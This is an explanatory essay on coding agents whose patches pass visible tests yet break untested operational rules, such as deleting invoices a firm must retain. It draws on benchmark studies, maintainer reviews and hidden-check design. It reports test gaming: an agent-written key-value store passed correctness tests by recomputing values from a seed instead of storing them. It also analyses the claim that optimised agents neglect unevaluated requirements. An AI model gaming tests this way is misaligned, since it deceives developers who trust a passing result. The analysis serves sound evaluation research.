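# Visible pass, hidden fail: why coding agents' patches can pass the tests and still be operationally wrong

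## Patches, tests and operational contracts

A coding agent is a large language model that works on software by using tools in a loop. It reads files, edits them, runs commands, checks the results and tries again. Claude Code and Codex are examples. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) stress in *Position* that the language model is only one component, that the program around it supplies the tools, instructions and feedback, and that the same model can score very differently in different programs. The user typically gives the agent a task in plain English and access to a repository, the folder that holds a project's code, tests and documents.

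The agent produces a patch, a file that specifies which lines of the code to add, remove or change. Developers rely heavily on tests to judge a patch. A test is a small program that runs part of the code and compares the result with the one the test's author expected. For example, a test of a tax function might input a price of 100 and fail unless the function returns 120. A project's tests together form its test suite.

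*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned this everyday practice into a benchmark for language models. It contains 2,294 problems from 12 Python projects on GitHub, each a bug report or feature request that a human developer had already resolved. The model gets the request and the code as it stood before the human's fix. The grader applies the model's patch and runs two sets of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the human's fix, so they show whether the patch does what the request described. Pass-to-pass tests passed before the fix and must still pass, which catches patches that break something else. Each problem has an average of 9.1 fail-to-pass tests and a median of 51 further tests that check existing behaviour.

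A patch is rejected if it fails any test in either set. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) kept that rule for a subset of 500 problems that software developers had screened by hand. OpenAI has since stopped using the subset because some tests rejected correct patches and some of the answers had appeared in models' training data (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). But according to *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), nearly every coding benchmark still counts a task as solved once the patch passes a fixed test suite.

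Benchmarks differ in how much of the test suite the agent can see. SWE-bench shows it none of the grading tests. *SWE-bench Science* (2026) splits them into a public set, which the agent can use for debugging, and a private set, which a separate container loads only after the agent has submitted its patch. A visible test is one that the agent can read or run while it works. A hidden check is a program that the agent cannot see while it works, which the evaluator runs on the finished patch to test one requirement. Hidden checks can still be public. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026), for instance, publishes its grading programs along with the tasks.

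Hiding a test does not widen what it covers. As Gorinova and colleagues note, both sets of SWE-bench tests come from the human developer's original change, so they check what that developer thought worth checking at the time. A running system usually has to obey many rules that these tests don't check.

### The deleted invoices

Suppose a firm sells subscriptions online, and its "delete my account" button does half the job: it removes the customer's login and leaves everything else behind. A developer asks an agent to finish the function so that it deletes the customer's data. The agent looks up every table in the database that refers to a customer and submits this patch, in which a plus sign marks a new line:

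```
  def delete_account(customer):
      logins.delete(customer)
+     uploads.delete(customer)
+     messages.delete(customer)
+     invoices.delete(customer)
```

The visible tests create a customer with some uploads and messages, delete the account and check that the uploads and messages are gone. Older tests check that other customers' data remain. All the tests pass. But the last line also erases the customer's invoices, which the firm must keep for seven years under a retention policy in the same repository. No test creates an invoice, so deleting invoices couldn't make any test fail. The developer merges the patch, and the firm learns about the missing invoices at the next audit.

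A running system's operational contract is the set of rules it must obey, whether or not any test covers them. These rules are rarely collected in one place. Some come from law, some from company policy, and some from the needs of other programs that read the same data. Here the contract has at least three rules: the customer's uploads and messages must be deleted, other customers' data must be kept, and the invoices must be kept. The patch satisfies only the first two.

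A patch is operationally correct if it satisfies every clause of the contract, including clauses that nobody has tested. No evaluator observes this directly. An evaluator who thinks of the invoices can write a hidden check that creates one, deletes the account and then looks for the invoice. But if the contract also forbids deleting an account that is part of a lawsuit, and the evaluator has not thought of that, a patch can pass every hidden check and still be operationally wrong.

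Real firms fairly often face a clash between deleting data and retaining it. *Case Studies Erasure*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, describes a complaint about a company that refused to erase a person's data, saying that a consumer protection code for financial services obliged it to keep them. European data protection law allows a company to refuse erasure where a legal obligation makes it necessary to keep the data. A programmer who takes "delete my account" literally will erase data that the company must keep.

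### Four outcomes

The term "visible pass, hidden operational fail" for what happened to the invoices comes from Cooper Veit's short study *Good Tech, Messy Spec* (April 2026). Veit built 17 small security tasks in which project documents contain rules that the task text leaves out, and ran Claude models on them. His examples of operational contracts include limits on what each role may do, duties to retain data, and the meaning of old data after a migration.

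Veit's firm, Ashiba Research, sells evaluation and training environments to frontier AI laboratories, and he presents the study as a sample of that work. So he has a commercial reason to find that ordinary tests miss important failures. But he published all 17 tasks with their hidden checks, and he kept the seven on which both main models succeeded in every run. The study's small size is a bigger weakness. Most tasks got three or four runs per model, and the two main models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, date from May 2025. The name is useful even if one doubts the results.

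Crossing the visible result with the hidden one gives four possible outcomes for any patch.

| | Passes all hidden checks | Fails at least one hidden check |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes all visible tests** | Full pass | Hidden failure |
| **Fails at least one visible test** | Obeys the checked rules but breaks or lacks the requested function | Fails on both counts |

A full pass is the best result an evaluation can report, but it does not prove that the patch is operationally correct. A hidden failure, which Veit calls a "visible pass, hidden operational fail", is the dangerous outcome because the developer sees the tests pass and has no reason to look further. A patch that fails on both counts does little harm in practice, because the visible tests catch it and the agent or the developer will revise it.

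The bottom-left outcome is rare. One of Veit's tasks concerned OAuth, a widely used standard under which a program gets a temporary token to act on a user's behalf. In all three valid runs, Claude Opus 4 followed the security documents and passed every hidden check, including those on how long a token stays valid and what happens when somebody presents an old one again. In two of the three, it also broke the ordinary exchange of tokens, which the documents were meant to protect and the visible tests covered.

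An empty patch can also land in the same cell. The unfinished deletion function never touched the invoices, so leaving it unchanged would pass a hidden check that only looks for surviving invoices. Veit's tasks exclude this case because the untouched code must fail the hidden checks as well as the visible ones.

Most of the interest lies in the top row, and the usual measure uses only that row. The hidden-fail rate is the share of patches with at least one failed hidden check among those that pass all visible tests:

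hidden-fail rate = hidden failures ÷ (full passes + hidden failures)

If an agent submits 100 patches, 60 pass the visible tests and 15 of those 60 fail a hidden check, the rate is 25%. The 40 patches that fail the visible tests are excluded, so the rate measures how far a developer can trust a visible pass. An agent that rarely passes the visible tests can still have a low rate.

### Four degrees of "unstated"

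A hidden failure shows that a patch broke a rule, but not whether the agent could have known the rule. People who argue about hidden checks often mean different things when they call a requirement "unstated", so it helps to separate four degrees, starting with requirements that are in fact stated.

A requirement can be stated explicitly in the task. The developer asks the agent to delete the customer's data, so a patch that leaves the uploads behind has not done the job. Yao and colleagues count a requirement as explicit if an auditor can quote the clause of the task text that contains it, which is a good practical test.

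A documented requirement, such as the seven-year rule for invoices, is missing from the task text but written somewhere in the material the agent was given. Veit puts such rules in "authority documents", which are project documents such as policies, designs or incident reports that state operational rules. Code can also state such requirements. In *GameLogicBench*, a set of 72 tasks on the rules of video games, Che, Ge and colleagues (2026) treat a constant or a data table elsewhere in the project as sufficient notice and expect the agent to go and read it.

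Conventional requirements are those that appear nowhere in the project but that a competent professional would apply anyway. For example, a decent web developer would not let one customer delete another customer's account, even if nothing in the repository forbids it. Quality auditors have long used this idea. The European Union Agency for Railways' glossary entry *Requirement* reproduces the definition in the auditing standard ISO 19011, which describes a requirement as a need or expectation that is "stated, generally implied or obligatory", where "generally implied" refers to custom or common practice. A legal duty that no project file mentions probably belongs at this degree too, if a competent person in that line of work would know of it.

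Deciding what counts as a convention is difficult. When the task text implies a requirement but does not state it, Yao and colleagues check how many models skip it. They consider every model with patches that passed the benchmark's own tests, and say that a model skips the requirement if most of its passing patches violate it. If more than half of the models skip it, they class the requirement as ambiguous, attribute the violations to the task text and do not hold them against any patch. If half or fewer skip it, they conclude that a reader could have inferred it. This method takes little effort and can be repeated, but it measures what current models usually do, so a professional norm that most models skip is classed as ambiguous. Yao and colleagues themselves warn that skipping a requirement does not make it ambiguous. The method seems too lenient for operational rules, where the worry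 is that most models skip them.

The last category is undiscoverable requirements, which neither the given material nor professional convention would reveal. For example, the firm's finance director might have agreed with an auditor by phone to keep one reseller's invoices for ten years. Careful reading would not reveal that agreement. OpenAI's account of its screening of SWE-bench describes a real case, in which the request was about a scikit-learn setting that had no effect. To pass, a patch had to issue a deprecation warning that the request never mentioned, using the exact wording the developers had agreed on in a discussion the agent could not see. OpenAI later found that tests for another project, pylint, import a function called `get_annotation`. The task text does not mention that name, and a patch that solves the problem under any other name crashes the tests.

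The telephone call and the warning text are both undiscoverable, but only the ten-year rule is part of the firm's operational contract. A patch that breaks the rule does damage and is operationally incorrect, even though nobody could reasonably blame the agent. According to a note in the quality standard ISO 9000, which ERA also reproduces, a supplier may need to meet expectations that are neither stated, implied nor obligatory to achieve high customer satisfaction. The required wording of the warning comes from an overspecified test, one that rejects a valid solution because it demands a detail the requirements leave open. Many other wordings would have served scikit-learn's users equally well. Some benchmark designers exclude both kinds of undiscoverable requirement from grading. Che and colleagues allow no scoring on facts that only the task's author knows, and *Relic* (2026) likewise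 states that test instances may be hidden but requirements should not.

The degree depends on what the agent is given, so the same rule can move from one degree to another. In Veit's OAuth task, an incident report limits access tokens to five minutes. Veit removed the documents and ran Claude Sonnet 4 once more on the same code with the same prompt. The model still detected replayed tokens and applied a 90-day lifetime that the hidden checks required, which it could do from general knowledge of OAuth, but it set the access tokens to last 60 minutes. The first two rules were conventional all along. The five-minute rule was a documented requirement in the ordinary runs and became undiscoverable when the documents were removed.

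## What a passing test suite proves and what it does not

When a test suite passes, it proves that the program gave the expected results in the situations the tests set up. Developers usually want to conclude something broader, that the program will behave properly in use. The deleted invoices show that this conclusion can be false, and the general argument behind them is short:

1. A test suite runs a program in finitely many situations and compares finitely many results with the expected ones.
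2. The operational contract contains a clause that no test exercises, meaning that a patch could break the clause without changing any of those results.
3. Therefore a patch can pass every test and still break the contract.

A finite test suite can be conclusive if it covers every possible input. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. There are only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, so a tester can try them all, and a circuit that passes adds correctly. But the same tests don't measure the circuit's speed, power use or tolerance to heat, so even here a pass proves only that the addition is correct.

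Most of the weight therefore rests on the claim that some clause goes unexercised. Passing would be enough if every patch that breaks a clause also failed at least one test:

for every patch p and clause c: if p breaks c, then p fails some test t in the suite.

*Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries* (2021) recounts that Goodenough and Gerhart asked in 1975 what a test must exercise for its success to imply that the program has no errors. The question has an answer for some abstract machines. *Intrinsic Properties of Complete Test Suites* (2015) analyses suites that expose every faulty machine with up to a given number of states, but these suites may miss faulty machines with more states.

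For ordinary software, developers often rely on code coverage, the share of the code that runs during the tests. The invoice patch has 100% coverage in the visible tests, which run even the line that deletes invoices. But the test customer has no invoices, so that line deletes nothing during the tests.

In practice, a suite only needs to catch the bad patches that agents actually submit, not every conceivable one. Whether a particular suite does this is an empirical question. The argument shows that hidden failures are possible, but not how common they are.

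### Sixty passes in a row

Statistics seems to offer a way to get from finitely many tests to a claim about real use. Suppose a tester picks situations at random from the program's real use, each independently of the others, and the program fails in a share p of all such situations. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long run of passes is unlikely, so a long run of passes is evidence that p is small. To find the largest failure rate that would still produce n straight passes 5% of the time, the tester solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

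p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 60 this is about 4.9%, so after 60 passes and no failures, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the program fails in less than that share of real uses. The bound shrinks slowly. A thousand passes bring it down to 0.3%, and reaching one failure in 10,000 uses takes about 30,000. In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues apply the same formula in reverse and find that 1,000 random tests miss a bug affecting one input in 10,000 about 90% of the time.

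Passing the roughly 60 tests that come with a typical SWE-bench problem doesn't show that a patch is wrong less than 5% of the time, mainly because the bound covers only the failures that the tests can detect. Suppose the firm with the deleted invoices ran its function on 60 customers drawn at random from its real database, and each time checked only that the uploads and messages were gone. All 60 tests would pass, and so would 60 million, even though the function was also deleting invoices. The bound limits the rate at which uploads or messages survive, but it doesn't limit the rate at which the function violates a clause that no test checks, however large n becomes.

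Even if each test did compare everything with the contract, the bound would provide little information about rules that rarely apply. If one customer in 200 is involved in a lawsuit, and the patch wrongly deletes the data of every such customer, its overall failure rate is 0.5%. It would pass 60 random tests about 74% of the time, despite breaking the rule on lawsuits every time the rule applied. The bound also counts all failures equally, whether the patch destroys evidence or misspells a name.

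Developers write visible tests for cases that seem important or that have broken before, so the tests are not a random sample. They aren't independent either, because developers often reuse the same made-up customer across dozens of them. Amrollahi and colleagues accept that hand-picked tests can catch known kinds of bug far more often than random ones would, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from 60 hand-picked passes.

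The formula assumes that the tests had no influence on the patch, but an agent runs the visible tests, revises its patch and runs them again until they pass. Suppose each patch fails in 10% of real uses. One such patch has only a 0.2% chance of passing 60 random tests, but if an agent tries 100 such patches, with faults in different places, the chance that at least one passes is about 16%. A real agent also reads the error messages, which helps it to repair real faults but also to fit the patch to the tests. As Krentsel and colleagues put it, the evaluator then serves as both the signal to optimise and the final judge.

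### The key-value store that didn't store

A key-value store is a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) used coding agents to write such stores from scratch, each specialised to one kind of workload. Krentsel and colleagues, an overlapping group at UC Berkeley, cite that work and report that one candidate was about six times faster and passed every correctness test but did not store the values.

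The benchmark had filled the store with values from a predictable generator. The agent's program kept only the seed, the number from which the generator starts, and recomputed each value whenever the benchmark read it. The speed alone might not have exposed this. Liu and colleagues report that their synthesised stores beat the best existing alternative by as much as 4.6 times, so a sixfold gain was surprising but not absurd.

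Krentsel and colleagues blame two gaps. The requirement gap is the difference between what the people responsible for a system want and what they have written down. Here, nobody had written that the store must keep whatever values its users supply. The model gap is the difference between the conditions assumed in testing and those in which the program will run ("model" here means a picture of the environment, not a language model). The benchmark used predictable values, unlike those real users supply.

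They say that narrowing one gap need not narrow the other, meaning that more realistic values would not add the missing rule to the requirements. That's true, though it slightly understates how much realistic values would help. Random values alone would have caught this particular trick, because a program can't recompute values that follow no pattern, but they would not have caught a store that keeps everything in memory and loses it in a crash.

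The deleted invoices show more clearly that the two problems are independent. If a developer gives the test customer an invoice, the tests still pass because none of them checks for the invoice afterwards. If the developer instead adds a check that every invoice the customer had is still there, the tests also pass because the test customer never had one. The faulty patch fails the tests only if the developer makes both changes.

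The missing invoice check may not be a requirement gap, since the firm had written down the seven-year rule. Krentsel and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for cases where the evaluator accepts a program that breaks a recorded requirement under conditions the testing was supposed to cover. The missing check is an evaluation gap if the retention policy counts as part of the requirements, and a requirement gap if only the task text counts. The distinction matters because they think an evaluation gap can in principle be closed, while nobody can generally certify that the other two gaps are closed in an open and changing world. If written policies count as requirements, documented rules are the more hopeful case, because somebody has already stated the rule and only has to turn it into a test.

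They are pessimistic about the requirement gap because of how people form intentions. People can often judge a behaviour when they see it without being able to state the rule in advance, and the Berkeley group admit that they never thought to specify that a store must store things. People also discover what they want as they go. A manager may realise that large refunds need human approval only after an agent has paid the first four-figure one. As for the model gap, the world can change after the tests have passed. For example, a driver update can reduce the memory available to a program and crash it, even though the program ran fine when it was accepted.

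The argument is plausible, but the paper is a position paper built on chosen examples, and it doesn't estimate how often either gap causes harm. The requirement gap has a further problem: what people really want has, by definition, no authoritative written form, so after almost any failure one can say that the requirements fell short of it. The two gaps are useful for sorting failures and deciding what to repair, but they don't predict which patches will fail.

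The store is an example of test gaming, in which a program passes the tests through a shortcut that doesn't do the requested work. Most researchers call this reward hacking, and *SpecBench* (2026) is an attempt to measure it in coding agents. Recomputing the values made the program faster, so a search for speed favoured it. Deleting the invoices, by contrast, was an ordinary oversight that gained the agent nothing, and a team that checks only for cheating will not find it.

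### Does optimisation make neglect inevitable?

Wang and Huang (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that an agent optimised against an incomplete evaluation will systematically neglect whatever the evaluation leaves out. The idea comes from economics, where Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to ones that are easy to measure.

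Their main result needs these assumptions:

- The quality of the work has several dimensions, and the evaluation covers only some of them.
- The agent's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
- The agent has a limited amount of effort to divide among the dimensions, and extra effort on any one of them brings diminishing returns.
- The agent behaves as if it were maximising a weighted sum of the qualities.

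The weights do most of the work. Let w be how much a dimension really matters to the agent's principal (the person or firm it works for), and let r be how much the evaluation rewards it. A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how far the evaluation, rather than the principal's real goals, drives the agent. The weight the agent effectively uses is

- λr + (1 − λ)w for a dimension that the evaluation covers, and
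- (1 − λ)w for a dimension that it omits.

An omitted dimension loses a fraction λ of its proper weight, and nothing offsets the loss. The agent therefore puts less effort into it than the principal would want, and the overall result is worse than the same total effort could have achieved.

Suppose an agent divides its effort between two equally important dimensions, the requested function (tested) and the retention rule (untested), and quality on each is the square root of effort. The ideal split is 50:50. If w and r are both 1 and λ is 0.5, the effective weights are 1 and 0.5, and the agent splits its effort 80:20. If λ is 0.1, the split is about 55:45. The theorem establishes the direction of the distortion, but its size depends on λ. Wang and Huang propose estimating λ by comparing an agent's behaviour with and without evaluation, but they report no such measurement.

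The assumption that evaluation covers only part of quality fits coding agents very well, since few test suites cover a whole operational contract. The assumption that the agent responds to evaluation is also plausible. An agent that can run the visible tests works on its patch until they pass, and training on automatically graded coding tasks pushes models in the same direction. It is still unknown how strongly this leads models to neglect untested rules.

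The assumption about limited effort fits less well. In the model, effort on one dimension always takes effort away from another, and the agent uses its whole budget because more effort always helps. An agent that stops as soon as the tests pass has effort left over. It may neglect the retention rule just as badly, but it does so because it stopped early, and a larger budget would not help.

Obeying a rule also doesn't always take separate effort. The correct deletion function is one line shorter than the faulty one. The agent's only extra work is reading the retention policy, which it might find anyway while exploring the repository for the tested part of the task. Wang and Huang accept that such overlaps weaken the effect. They say the effect persists as long as some omitted dimension is imperfectly correlated with all the covered ones. That is true in their model, but the effect could be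 very small.

Their second result is that if an agent has T tools and a fixed fraction of the pairs interact, the number of things that can go wrong grows roughly with the square of T. Ten tools make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast, the share of quality that the evaluation covers shrinks towards zero. This may well matter for an agent that sends emails, issues refunds and edits records in a live system. It matters much less for the correctness of a finished patch, because the subscription firm's contract has the same clauses whether the agent that wrote the patch had three tools or thirty.

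I think Wang and Huang's result gives good reason to expect coding agents to neglect untested rules, but it doesn't prove that reward hacking is inevitable in these agents, which is roughly how their abstract presents it. The weighted-sum assumption, which they state separately from the axioms they call undeniable, is quite open to dispute.

### "Write better tests"

Writing better tests often exposes these failures. Amrollahi and colleagues report that when researchers expanded the test suite for HumanEval, an early benchmark of short programming problems, about a third of the solutions that had previously passed failed. Any team that knows invoices must survive account deletion should test for it.

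But better tests help only with rules that somebody has identified. HumanEval was easy to strengthen because each problem already says what the function should return, and the old tests merely lacked enough inputs. Software can generate inputs by the thousand. It can create customers with every combination of uploads, messages and invoices, delete them all and record what disappears. It will then report that the invoices disappeared. Whether that is a bug or the whole point of the function depends on the retention rule, which no quantity of inputs will supply. (A badly written extra test can also reject correct patches, which is a separate problem.)

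A more sophisticated version of the reply is that teams can look for the rules they have missed. Krentsel and colleagues recommend asking hostile reviewers to write programs that satisfy the stated requirements while defeating their purpose. They also suggest having agents construct awkward cases and ask the responsible people which behaviour is right. For example, the firm would have avoided a lot of trouble if its agent had asked whether deleting a customer should also delete that customer's invoices. Teams can then write a test for each rule they discover.

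These tests can't show a team that it has found every rule, so it shouldn't treat a pass as proof that a patch is correct. I don't think this makes them futile. A firm that finds and tests the twenty rules that are most expensive to break is far safer than one that tests none, even if it has missed a twenty-first.

### "Use proofs"

Amrollahi and colleagues favour the more radical solution of requiring proofs as well as tests in coding benchmarks. The evaluator first writes a formal specification, a mathematical statement of what the program must do. The model then has to supply a proof that its program meets the specification, and a small trusted program checks each step. Because the proof covers every permitted input instead of a sample, there is no sampling error. It would cover, for example, arrays large enough to trigger the overflow bug that remained in Java's binary search for nearly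 a decade because nobody had tested arrays of that size.

They also tested how well models could do this in practice. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 each wrote short programs in Lean, a language designed for machine-checked proofs, for 189 tasks from the Verina benchmark and 153 from VeriBench. If a program passed its tests, the same model had up to 50 attempts to prove it correct, and then up to 50 to prove it wrong by finding a counterexample.

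| Model and benchmark | Proved correct | Passed the tests, nothing proved | Failed the tests | Rejected before testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Verina | 15% | 60% | 5% | 20% |
| GPT-5.1, Verina | 19% | 53% | 4% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, VeriBench | 1% | 39% | 40% | 21% |
| GPT-5.1, VeriBench | 1% | 28% | 34% | 37% |

Most programs that passed their tests were never proved correct or incorrect. The experiment shows that these models had difficulty producing proofs, even for single functions whose specifications someone else had written. It doesn't show that the tests were misleading, because the models never proved a passing program wrong and, as Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge, the programs may have been correct. Neither model is current, and I expect newer ones to do better.

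Even if models become excellent at proofs, the evaluator still has to write the specification, and a proof won't catch a rule that the specification gets wrong or leaves out. For the account function, the evaluator might write "after deletion, the customer has no uploads and no messages, and other customers' data is unchanged". The faulty patch, which deletes the invoices, satisfies this, and a model could prove it. The evaluator might instead formalise the developer's request more literally, as "after deletion, no table contains a record that refers to the customer". The faulty patch provably meets this specification too, but the correct patch violates it by keeping the invoices.

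This happens in mathematics too, where specifications are much cleaner. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, reports that researchers compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, with the version in Lean. They found that at one point the Lean version needed a stronger assumption and so established a weaker result. The researchers concluded that the Lean code did not verify the written argument as it stood, but they did not conclude that the written proof was wrong.

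Proofs also rely on assumptions about the environment. A proof that a database survives crashes may depend on the disk saving data when told to, and some disks don't. In the terms of Krentsel and colleagues, a sound proof closes the evaluation gap but leaves the requirement and model gaps unchanged. A proof is still worth having for rules that are stable, important and easy to state, such as "No code outside the archive module may delete an invoice." Writing a specification also forces people to state their assumptions, which sometimes helps them notice a missing rule.

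### What maintainers reject

The formal argument doesn't show how much a passing suite misses in practice. To find out, METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, showed passing patches to four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches covering 95 tasks and said whether they would merge each one or ask for changes. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written a given patch.

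Reviewers disagree and standards drift, so METR slipped in 47 of the original human patches, which their projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of them. METR used this rate as its baseline, so if the maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, the model's adjusted score is 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still about 24 percentage points below the test scores. METR's summary is that roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

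These rejections are strong evidence that a patch can pass the tests without satisfying a maintainer, but weaker evidence about hidden failures. The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection, and the options included poor code quality, breaking other code and failing to fix the reported problem. Only the last two resemble a breach of an operational contract, since poorly written code may still work. Maintainers can also miss problems, so a merged patch isn't necessarily operationally correct.

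The conditions were also somewhat unfair to the agents, which had one attempt each and could not respond to comments as a human contributor would. METR explicitly declines to conclude that the models are incapable of passing review. The five models are also old, ranging from the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet of 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 of September 2025, and METR saw code quality improve between some of them, so I would not assume that the figure of one half still holds for current models.

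### What gets reverted

*Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable results. It covers 3.52 million code changes between April 2025 and April 2026 at a large technology company. The paper doesn't name the company but lists Google as the researchers' affiliation. The company's tools recorded which parts of each change came from AI, so the researchers did not have to guess. In C++, a language common in software that has to run fast, they compared changes written mostly by AI with changes written mostly by people.

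Builds, which automatically compile and check the code, failed about 1.3 times as often for the AI changes as for human ones. The AI changes also drew 1.9 times as many review comments that the author had to resolve before submitting. After submission, though, developers reverted, or undid, the AI changes slightly less often, at about 0.9 times the human rate. Developers usually revert a change because it caused trouble.

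These results are compatible with METR's. METR asked what reviewers would block, whereas Tran and colleagues counted reverts after real reviewers had blocked or fixed whatever they objected to. The low revert rate therefore reflects the combined effect of the AI, the build system and the reviewers. It suggests that a company with thorough checks and attentive reviewers can use a great deal of AI-written code without many obvious breakages, but not that the tests alone would have been enough.

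The comparison has other limits. The AI changes were larger, with a median of 89 changed lines against 33, which could explain some of the additional build failures and comments. They also contained more new code, which may be less likely to need reverting because fewer other programs depend on it yet. The study also combines simple autocompletion with agents that write whole patches, and combines different models from across a year.

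Even a perfect comparison of revert rates would detect only some kinds of failure. For a revert to happen, somebody has to notice a problem, trace it to a particular change and decide that undoing it is the best remedy. Reverts are therefore a good signal of crashes and broken features but a poor one of slow or silent damage. In Tran and colleagues' data, compute use over the year grew about 5% more for functions written mostly by AI than for those written mostly by people, and memory use grew about 8% more. These functions had passed review and gone into production, and the increases never showed up in the reverts.

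Revert rates also miss problems that developers fix with a further change instead of a revert, and they depend heavily on timing. The patch that deletes invoices would build without errors, and a reviewer who didn't know the retention policy would probably approve it. Until the audit, it would count as a change that nobody needed to revert. Reverting it after the audit would stop further deletions but would not bring back the invoices.

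## How a hidden operational check is built

A hidden check can catch a patch like the invoice-deleting one before anyone merges it. To build one, an evaluator has to choose a rule in advance, put it where the agent will see it, keep it out of the visible tests and write a program that detects when a patch breaks it. Veit's study describes one of its tasks in enough detail to follow each of these steps.

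### The parts of an environment

Veit calls each of his 17 tasks an environment. At the centre is a small program with a known security bug. It runs on Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript on servers, and needs no outside packages, so an update to somebody else's library can't change the results. The model receives:

- the code, including the bug
- two to four authority documents
- the task text, which describes the visible bug
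- the visible tests, which check that the program does its ordinary job.

It does not receive the three hidden checks, each of which is meant to test a documented requirement.

Veit based fourteen of the environments on OWASP's *Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)* and the other three on OAuth 2.1, both published standards. The ASVS lists requirements for secure web applications, and testers also use it to check applications. Veit says he chose topics that had many testable requirements, without looking at pilot results.

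The hidden checks are ordinary code that calls functions in the patched program and compares the results with the expected ones. No language model takes part in the grading. A model could judge vaguer rules, such as "handle errors sensibly", but Che and colleagues point out that it may reach different verdicts on the same submission. Code returns the same verdict every time, but it can only check rules with precise, observable consequences.

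### Three versions of the program

Before testing any model, the evaluator needs some evidence that the hidden checks work. Veit runs both sets of tests on three versions of each program, a procedure he calls three-state calibration.

| Version | Visible tests | Hidden checks |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (the code with the bug still in it) | Fail | Fail |
| Bad candidate | Pass | Fail |
| Good candidate | Pass | Pass |

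All 17 environments gave the intended result in all three states, which makes 51 successful validations. (The study also has 51 hidden checks, but that is a coincidence of three checks and three states.)

A check that fails on the baseline is only weak evidence that the bug is real, because it can also fail for an unrelated reason, such as a broken test set-up. *GameEngineBench* (2026), a set of coding tasks in a networked game engine, therefore doesn't count failures caused only by the set-up. If the same check passes on the good candidate, which is a repaired program, the set-up probably works. The good candidate also proves that at least one patch can meet all the requirements at once.

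The bad candidate is the most informative of the three. Veit writes it by hand and notes which rules it breaks, trying to produce the fix a competent programmer would write if they had missed those rules. Since the bad and good candidates both pass the visible tests, a difference in their hidden results must come from something the visible tests don't measure. Without a bad candidate, the hidden checks might just repeat the visible tests.

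Calibration therefore proves that two particular patches exist, a bad one b and a good one g, such that

b and g both pass the visible tests, b fails the hidden checks, and g passes them.

An evaluator would like to know something much stronger:

for every patch p that passes the visible tests, p passes the hidden checks if and only if p obeys the rules they are meant to test.

Calibration confirms this for only two of the many possible patches, so the hidden checks could still reject a valid patch that differs from the good candidate or accept a faulty patch that differs from the bad one. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) recommends judging stricter tests on both kinds of error, since a test that rejects more faulty patches can also reject more valid ones.

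*SWEPatchTest* (2026) describes a test for a bug in Caddy, a web server, which refused to start if its configuration listed several default addresses. The test failed on the buggy code and passed on the reference patch, as it should, but it also accepted an incorrect patch and rejected a correct one, according to the benchmark's official labels. One difference from the official tests was that it ignored the order of the addresses. Only a bad candidate with the addresses in the wrong order would have exposed that gap.

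### A leak between customers

Veit describes one environment in full, ASVS-AUTHZ-0001. "AUTHZ" stands for authorization, the rules on who may do what. The program is a project management service that several companies share. Each company is a "tenant", and its employees should see only their own company's projects.

The visible bug is that the search function looks through every project without checking which tenant owns it. An employee of one company can therefore find another company's projects. The functions that list, open, update and delete projects have the same flaw.

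The model gets three authority documents. An incident report describes the leak and the repairs it calls for. A data classification document lists the billing code, one of the fields in each project's record, as something only administrators may handle. The third document sets out five authorization principles:

1. Searches return only projects that belong to the user's own tenant.
2. Before acting on a single project, the program checks that the user's tenant owns it.
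3. Each role may edit only certain fields.
4. If a user asks for another tenant's project, the program responds as though the project did not exist.
5. Only project managers and administrators may delete projects.

The fourth principle concerns a subtle leak. If the program answers "Forbidden", it confirms that the project exists, so an outsider could try project numbers one after another and learn which ones belong to other companies without opening any of them. Answering "Not found" doesn't reveal whether the project exists.

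The third and fifth principles have little to do with the leak, since they restrict people within one company. A patch could separate the tenants perfectly and still let any employee change a billing code or delete a project. The good candidate prevents this with a role-permission map, a table in the code that lists the fields each role may edit, and a separate restriction on deletion. Together they amount to this:

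| Role | Name and description | Status | Billing code | Delete the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Project manager | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Developer | No | Yes | No | No |

The first hidden check opens another tenant's project and passes only if the program throws the error "Not found" (to throw an error is to stop and report that the request failed). The second concerns roles. In simplified form, it does this:

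```
expect_error(   update(developer,       project, billingCode = "B-7") )
expect_error(   update(project_manager, project, billingCode = "B-7") )
expect_success( update(administrator,   project, billingCode = "B-7") )
expect_error(   delete(developer,       project) )
```

Without the third line, a patch that refused every change to the billing code would pass. The last hidden check tries to update and delete another tenant's project. It passes only if the error messages contain "Not found" and none of a short list of revealing words, including "forbidden", "denied" and "tenant".

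The bad candidate adds a tenant check to every affected function, which stops the leak described in the task. But it returns "Forbidden" when a user requests another tenant's project, which fails the first and third checks, and it puts no limits on roles, which fails the second. The good candidate passes all three.

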